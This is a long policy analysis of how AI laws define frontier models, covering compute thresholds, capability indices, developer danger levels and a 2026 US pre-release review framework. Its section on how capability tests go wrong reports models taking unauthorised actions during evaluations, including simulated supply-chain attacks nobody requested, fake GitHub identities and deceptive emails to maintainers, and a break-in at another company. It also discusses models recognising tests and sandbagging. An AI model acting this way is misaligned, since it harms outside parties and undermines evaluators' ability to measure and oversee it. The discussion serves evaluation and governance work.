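Step 2 can go wrong by an even larger factor. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens of data, going through the data 164 times. That makes about 10 trillion training tokens and roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Counting the data once would give a figure 164 times too low.

### Estimating from the chips

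1. Find the number of chips and the number of seconds for which they ran.
2. Look up the peak speed of the chip, in operations per second, for the number format used in training.
3. Estimate utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieved on average.
4. Multiply all four.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. If 100,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold.

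Utilisation is usually the least certain number in this calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. But it assumed only 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less fully because the model has to write out many attempts at a problem. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the example would perform 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and stay below the American threshold. A company could therefore use the same chips for the same 90 days and end up above or below the threshold, depending on the kind of training it did.

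The calculation also depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally at any precision. A developer that measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak has to multiply that utilisation by the 8-bit peak, because using the 16-bit peak would give about half the correct total.

The Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate within 30%. It expects them to make the first estimate before the main training run starts and to keep tracking the total afterwards. The margin is sensible for a forecast, but it leaves unclear whether some models near the threshold exceed it. A provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

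### What belongs in the total

The formulas give the compute used in one training run, but a modern model is the product of many runs. As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It also lists exceptions, which may change as the technology does. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers the subject in a single sentence, which counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

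| Compute used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Include | Include |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Include | Include |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Include, with discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Include | Not mentioned |
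| Training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training separate reward models for reinforcement learning | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Leave out | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text, code or images that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the EU count includes the computing power used to generate all 100, because the developer needed the full set to choose from. The 6-times formula does not include this computing power. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 40 billion active parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^24 operations to generate 20 trillion tokens.

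The exception for public data can determine whether the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Suppose a company uses 8.2 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 0.9 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 1.4 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the EU presumes systemic risk. If the generated data had been public, the count would be 9.1 × 10^24 and there would be no presumption, although the model would be the same. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from everything else on the internet. That makes sense for text somebody else generated, but much less for text the company generated itself and then published.

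In California, it is unclear whether the computing power used to generate the same kind of data counts. A company that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 10^25 to generate the data would be a frontier developer under SB 53 only if both count. The cautious choice is to include both.

Neither text deals directly with a large training run that fails. Under the Commission's general rule, the compute used in a failed run should not count if the developer discards the weights and starts again, because the run contributed nothing to the final model except lessons for the developer's staff. If the developer resumes from a saved version, the compute used to produce that version should count. The amounts can be large. According to the title of Epoch's study of spending, final training runs account for only a minority of the computing power that developers pay for in research and development.

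In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the large model has 400 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Generating 2 trillion tokens with it takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations. Training a small model with 30 billion active parameters on those tokens and 8 trillion others takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The EU count for the small model is the sum of these last two figures, 3.4 × 10^24. That is about a third of the threshold, though much of what the small model can do came from a model whose training used twenty times the threshold.

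A distilled model's own count may not decide its classification. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a distilled version counts as a stage of the large model, it would presumably share that model's classification, however small its own count. A provider that wants to rely on the lower count should get the Commission's view first.

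### When another company changes the model

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model uses very little compute itself, but the resulting model builds on all the compute used to train the original. In the EU, the company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

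If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the test changes to a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, a company that spends 5 × 10^24 operations modifying a model like Llama becomes a provider with its own duties only if it neither knows nor can estimate how much compute Meta used. Those duties cover only the modification, but they include the ones for systemic risk. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each using just under a third of the original compute, and roughly double its training compute without any of them becoming a provider.

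SB 53 has a different gap, which appears when two companies train the same model in turn. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to do so. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a second company trains it further with 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer. A court might read the definition differently, because the law requires computing power used for later modifications to be added to that of the original training run.

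### Why compute says something about capability

The case for counting compute depends on scaling laws. When developers train similar models with more and more compute, the models' errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve, and models with fewer errors tend to be better at other tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute tracks prediction error, which tracks capability, which in turn tracks risk. The paper concedes that each of these relationships is loose, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

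Heim and Koessler still think training compute is the best measure available for picking out the models that deserve a closer look. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model, and developers can't easily game it. A developer can make a model do worse on a particular test without making it less useful, but cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a worse model. Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds to the user count in the EU's Digital Services Act, where 45 million monthly users make a platform "very large" and oblige it to assess its risks, though nobody thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that number.

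Under this scheme, a model whose training compute crosses the threshold must be reported and tested, and the test results determine most of the safeguards it needs. Crossing the threshold might by itself require a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, but developers could drop these if testing showed they were unnecessary.

A filter of this kind must not miss dangerous models, even if that means catching some harmless ones. Tests will clear the harmless models it catches, but a dangerous model it misses may never have to be tested. The useful evidence is therefore about how capable a model can be while staying below the threshold.

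The best recent evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated each model's training compute with the 6-times formula, and compared it with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, progress in methods shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and a remainder specific to each model.

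A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an improvement large enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance among the very best models, but it explained only 32% of the differences across the whole set. Even within the same company, and after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could match an inefficient one from the same company trained with 4 × 10^26, and the two would be on opposite sides of the American threshold.

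The frontier figure deserves some caution. It comes from breaking down the scores of two leading models, Llama 2 70B from the first period and GPT-4.5 from the last. Frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them, so any other factor would look small by comparison. The data also stop in March 2025, and the formula includes only parameters and training tokens, so it omits long computation when a model answers.

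*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how capable the best post-trained models are for a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than how capable the typical model is. This approach suits regulators better, because a regulator worried about what might fall below a threshold should care more about the upper limit of capability than the average.

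### How the link weakens

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but thought it could still serve as a first filter, which needs much less precision than a final judgement. They expected the relationship to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

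The best-known problem is that training methods improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last periods in their data, which are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5 times more efficient each year. If that rate continued, in just under two years a developer could use 10^25 operations to reproduce a model that now takes 10^26.

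The saving is far greater for someone who only wants to reach a fixed and fairly low standard. In the same study, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. These figures compare the first model to reach the standard with the smallest one to do so later, so they show what the most efficient developers can do and are a poor guide to a typical one.

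Estimates of the yearly rate vary widely with the method. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on four kinds of estimate. One of them, made by retraining old designs with and without particular innovations, shows much slower progress than the others. The paper also reports that the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. That range is not a sound basis for a compute threshold, because it includes the effects of cheaper chips, changes in what companies charge, and the practice of training small models for longer so that they cost less to run.

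As training methods improve, there can be reasons to raise a compute threshold as well as to lower it. Heim and Koessler point out that more small companies cross any given threshold when training gets cheaper, and that testing may show that models just above it are harmless. The case for lowering it is stronger where the concern is a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, because the compute needed to train a model that can give such help keeps falling.

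GPT-5 shows that more training compute does not always mean a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern of increasing compute. Still, a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute in late 2025 would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was newer and better.

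This also undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training. They gave it partly because fine-tuning then took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Reinforcement learning has since grown. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, thought it was possibly catching up with pre-training in chip time during 2025. The EU and California were right to count it.

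But adding post-training compute to the total doesn't fully solve the problem, because an operation spent on one kind of training may improve a model more than an operation spent on another. Epoch makes this point in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, with the training of reasoning models as its main example. One possible solution is a separate limit for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, includes one that would ban training above 10^24 operations in total and post-training above 10^23.

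### Computing power used after training

A model can also do better by working longer on each problem, or by trying many times and picking the best answer, and neither adds to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The paper suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts.

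That would be a hundredfold reduction, and it probably isn't available for every task. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that gains from extra inference can level off, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing power. Getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. Extra inference also adds a cost every time somebody uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

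*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. But the same model would then be above the threshold when one customer ran it for a week on a single problem and below it when another asked it for a recipe, so the developer could no longer know its legal position before release. It seems more workable to leave inference out of the count and give models plenty of computing power for inference when testing what they can do.

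### Finding mistakes in a count

The simplest check is to compare the results of both methods. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations from its model's design, while its bills show 150 million hours on H100 chips. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 5.3 × 10^26 operations, so the reported figure implies a utilisation of 17%, which is low for pre-training by Epoch's usual figures. Perhaps the chips spent much of their time on reinforcement learning or on experiments that don't count, or the developer has left something out. The bills don't show which explanation is right, but anyone checking the figure can use the gap to ask the developer how it used the remaining chip time.

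Chip hours also limit how much computing power a developer could have used. An H100 running constantly at its peak 16-bit speed needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold. A developer with only 20 million H100 hours in total can't have trained a model that crossed it, unless it used a faster number format.

Other signs of error are visible in the report itself:

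- The parameter figure is the total for a mixture-of-experts model, or the token figure is the size of the dataset when the developer used the data several times.
- A reasoning model has the same count as the base model from which the developer made it, which suggests that somebody left out the post-training.
- The implied utilisation is well above 50%, so the peak speed may belong to a different chip or number format.
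- The total is just below a threshold and depends on an exclusion, such as public synthetic data.

Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency within companies, so a low count for an unusually capable model is weaker evidence of a mistake.

Who can run these checks depends on the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but must rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. With a closed model, outsiders usually have neither number. The European Commission gets the estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider reached it, so it can at least repeat the calculation. Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they may not know which model those hours went into. They see nothing when a developer trains in its own data centre. A cloud company's records would also be incomplete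 if a developer split one run among several sites, which *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model without using a large, monitored cluster.

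## Testing whether a model's capabilities put it at the frontier

Training compute works as a first filter, but eventually someone has to test what the model can do. Tests can show how close the model comes to the best models of its time (the relative sense of "frontier") and whether it can do a particular dangerous thing (the danger sense).

### Distance from the leader

No single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can rank models for long. At first, nearly every model scores close to zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later all the good models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models from different years that were never tested on the same benchmark.

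The calculation gives every model a capability, C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers together, looking for the values that come closest to the scores on record. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

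Take two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

| Model's index score | Expected score on benchmark A (difficulty 140) | Expected score on benchmark B (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |

If a new model takes only benchmark B and scores 50%, its index score is 160, and it should get about 88% on A. The index can therefore rank it above an older model that took only A and scored 73%. However, a single result is weak evidence for a score, and a real model's results on different benchmarks rarely imply exactly the same score. For example, a model that scored 73% on A and 50% on B would get an index score between 150 and 160.

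Epoch put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, and it estimates the general trend at around 15 points a year. Suppose a law covers every model within 5 points of the leader. At 15 points a year, a leading model would drop out after about four months. Astra would leave the category once another model passed 172, which on the trend would happen around January 2027, even though Astra's capabilities would not have changed. The trend is an average of uneven jumps, so this could happen sooner. If a rival came out at 173, Astra would leave the category on the day of the rival's release.

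A wider margin keeps a leading model covered for longer, but it also covers more models. The Frontier Model Forum's rule, which compares a model with those in wide deployment for at least twelve months, amounts to a margin of roughly 15 points at the present rate of progress. Keeping a leading model covered for two years would take 30 points. With the leader at 167, a 30-point margin would cover every model above 137, including OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 (about 142) and presumably many cheaper models that match it.

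The index has two other weaknesses as a legal test. Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new results can shift the score of an old model. The score for o1 is 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a difference that hardly matters to a researcher but could matter to a company whose model is right at the legal threshold. A single number also hides what a model is unusually good at, so a model with a middling score could still be the best in the world at one dangerous task.

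### Danger levels in the developers' own rules

A danger level describes something harmful that a model could do or help with, and it does not change when other models improve. The best-developed examples are in the safety frameworks the companies write for themselves.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at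 the Critical level also need them during development.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI made this judgement itself under its 2025 framework, in which an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

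Evidence about cyber capability can be fairly direct, because testers can build a copy of a network and see whether the model breaks in. The UK government's AI Security Institute did something like this with a pre-release Astra after switching off OpenAI's cyber filters. According to The Next Web's report of 28 September, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed one in 6.3% of runs. The comparison shows that Astra was much more capable of such attacks or much more willing to carry them out, and probably both. It does not by itself establish that Astra reached the Critical level, which concerns well-defended systems in the real world.

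Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

This was also the developer's own judgement, and the evidence for such judgements is less direct than in cybersecurity because nobody can ethically let a volunteer finish building the weapon. Developers instead test the model on laboratory problems, ask biologists to probe it for dangerous advice, and run uplift trials. In these trials, one group plans a task with the model's help, another plans it with only the internet, and experts compare the plans. Somebody then has to judge what a better plan would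 mean in a real laboratory, where much of the difficulty is manual skill.

The lower boundary of CB-2 is especially hard to place. In June, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards, another of its models, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short of CB-2. That judgment may well be right, since helping an expert team with a known pathogen is different from helping it design a worse one, but outsiders need to see the reasoning to check it.

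The standard of proof matters as much as the definition. A developer that restricts a model whenever it can't rule out a given capability level will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but waiting until tests demonstrate that level will sometimes mean releasing a dangerous one. Failing to find a capability is a weak reason to place a model below a threshold, because it is much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can.

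### A capability test in federal policy

In June 2026, US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

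The order's test does not use training compute or revenue. It also leaves out biology, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien) collects responses from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman wanted the test to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien wanted the NSA to consider models that a company plans to keep in-house, because companies often keep their most capable models in-house for a long time before anyone else can use them.

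A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences, although press accounts usually describe it as coming before public release. If those partners have the model for a month before the public does, the government could have it for up to a month before they do.

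All this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licence requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes gaps that could result if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

#### What the secret framework reportedly covers

The administration finished a more detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings, who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

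If that account is accurate, the framework adds a relative test to the order's danger test, and a model must meet both. A model that can attack a power grid would then leave the category once there were better models, as in the four-month example. The classified threshold may deal with this, but people outside the process can't tell.

The exclusion of open-weight models is odder, because a check before release matters more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme would have struggled to reach those models anyway, because it relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).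 American open-weight developers would be easier to reach, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told the industry they might extend the framework to open models.

Axios reports that during the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, in which case the framework would restrain internal deployment, at least for 30 days. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

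Some evidence suggests that officials were treating at least one model as covered before the framework was final. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog report based on a government letter and index, describes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners with clearance for early access to a covered model. The framework, a seven-page document, is dated 31 July.

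#### Whether it is really voluntary

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps and the framework together amount to licensing without a statute. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the lack of public rules and of any way to go to court.

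The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, since a company deciding whether to volunteer would know what had happened to Anthropic. It is less persuasive about the framework, because export controls are a separate power that the government could have used with or without a definition of covered frontier models.

#### For and against keeping it secret

The complaints come from people who otherwise disagree. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was "concocting" a licensing regime behind closed doors. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish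 the framework, in a letter first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the signatories argue that secrecy helps the largest developers because they have seen the rules and most smaller and open-source companies have not.

A Semafor columnist partly defended the secret tests. He accepted that they don't inspire confidence but thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, their real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, and a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. The administration takes a stronger legal position, claiming in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

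It is easy to justify keeping the test questions secret, because a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers and developers could train on published tasks. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the categories of capability that bring a model under review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Publishing the categories but not the tests would let a developer predict whether its model was likely to be covered. It would also make it easier to design a model to fall just below the threshold, but export thresholds have the same drawback and officials have accepted it.

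Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the documents on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

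Other official information has also become scarce. In June the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

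The newest federal arrangement, an accord of 29 September, is broader than the order but also voluntary. Six companies promised internal controls in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines of the end of 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The accord does not change what the NSA's test measures.

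### How capability tests go wrong

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that its scores no longer distinguish between them. Under the formula behind the Epoch index, a model with an index score of 180 should get 98.2% on benchmark A from the earlier example, and a model with a score of 190 should get 99.3%. The ten-point gap represents about eight months of progress, but it produces a difference of only about one percentage point on the benchmark, which a few faulty questions could hide. Danger levels raise a different problem, because developers often use an easy test to show that a model is *below* a level. Once a model passes that test, they need a harder one to tell whether it has reached the level.

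Testers can also underestimate what a model can do. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and an attacker who can check whether an attack worked needs only one success. Good elicitation therefore requires many attempts, along with plenty of computing power, suitable tools, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and enough time. Bearman says that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and he wants government testers to be able to use the full period of up to 30 days that the order allows.

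Thorough testing carries risk. Nolan reports that the UK institute deliberately gave two models internet access and turned off key cyber filters. It then counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails to software maintainers. In a separate case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems because a contractor had set up the test wrongly.

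The obvious remedy is a sealed and simplified environment, but that makes it easier for a model to recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told testers it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can't tell from a low score alone whether a model is weak or holding back, but they can look for sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of the task. If its score then rises sharply, it probably had most of the ability already.

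The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the program that passes a model its observations and carries out its moves. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with the standard harness it uses to compare companies. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

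A rule with an 80% threshold would have covered Astra with one harness and exempted it with the other. The 62.7% score is the fair one for ranking Astra against its rivals, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is the relevant one for deciding whether a model can do something dangerous, since a determined attacker will use the best software available. Even that score may be too low a year later, when somebody has written a better harness for the same model.

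### Why the test comes later than the compute count

Despite these faults, a capability test measures something much closer to what lawmakers care about than a compute threshold does. It can identify a small distilled model that the threshold would miss and rule out a large one that turns out to be harmless.

Developers can test a model's capabilities only once there is a model to run. They can test early versions during training, but the results will probably understate the finished model's abilities, because later training and better tools will add more. Testing a nearly finished model, as the White House reportedly prefers, is more accurate. But by then thieves may have had weeks to steal the weights, the company's staff may be relying on the model, and the launch is close.

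De Mooy proposes a public measure of compute or capability as an early screen, followed by classified tests. A company would have to repeat the tests after further training or a significant change to the tools around the model.

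## Which models and companies fall in the category today

In early December 2026, anyone can look up which AI models lead the rankings, but outsiders don't know how much computing power was used to train them. The relative test therefore gives fairly clear results for the best models, while outsiders can usually say only that these models probably exceed the EU and US compute thresholds.

### The leading group

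Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable's score, eight days after Fable 5.2, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

A law that covered every model within 5 points of the leader would still include the older GPT-6 Astra, but only barely, and only if it used Astra's newest score. Epoch earlier published scores of 166 and 167 for Astra. Lee gives the 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the law used either earlier score, Astra would have left the category the day Fable 5.2 came out.

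Epoch has since changed its statistical method and can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator could use these probabilities instead of a points margin, and cover any model with at least a 10% chance of being more capable than the leader. In October, when Astra led, that rule would have covered Opus 5.5 but not Fable 5.1, although Epoch had earlier scored Fable 5.1 only 2 points below Astra.

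Other rankings differ on which model is first. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But it leads only at its maximum setting, and one setting lower the top models tie at 62, as Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Anthropic's own results show Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business workflows.

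These disagreements matter to customers, but they have little effect on a definition that says "match or exceed", because all three companies' best models plausibly match the leader. The definition also doesn't require a model to be good enough for any particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

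### The newest models against the rules

The table's information on the November releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a software blog's summary of the companies' announcements. The figures for the Chinese open-weight models date from September, when SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi put its own model at 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, Zhipu's at 45 and Moonshot's at 44. VentureBeat reported a score of 39 for DeepSeek's model. Claude Opus 5.5 led that month with 58. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so none of these scores can be compared with Fable 5.2's 65. For xAI, the table uses the company's own comparison at the August launch of Grok 4.6, as 9to5Mac reported it.

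In the table, D marks a fact the developer disclosed, and E marks an outside estimate or an inference from public evidence. The state column uses the 10^26-operation threshold that California, New York and Illinois share.

| Model | Capability relative to the leader | Training compute | Weights | Access | EU: systemic risk? | US states: frontier model? | Developer's revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
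| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | Leader on Epoch's index (E) | Unknown | Closed (D) | Released (D) | Very likely (E) | Likely (E) | Yes (E) |
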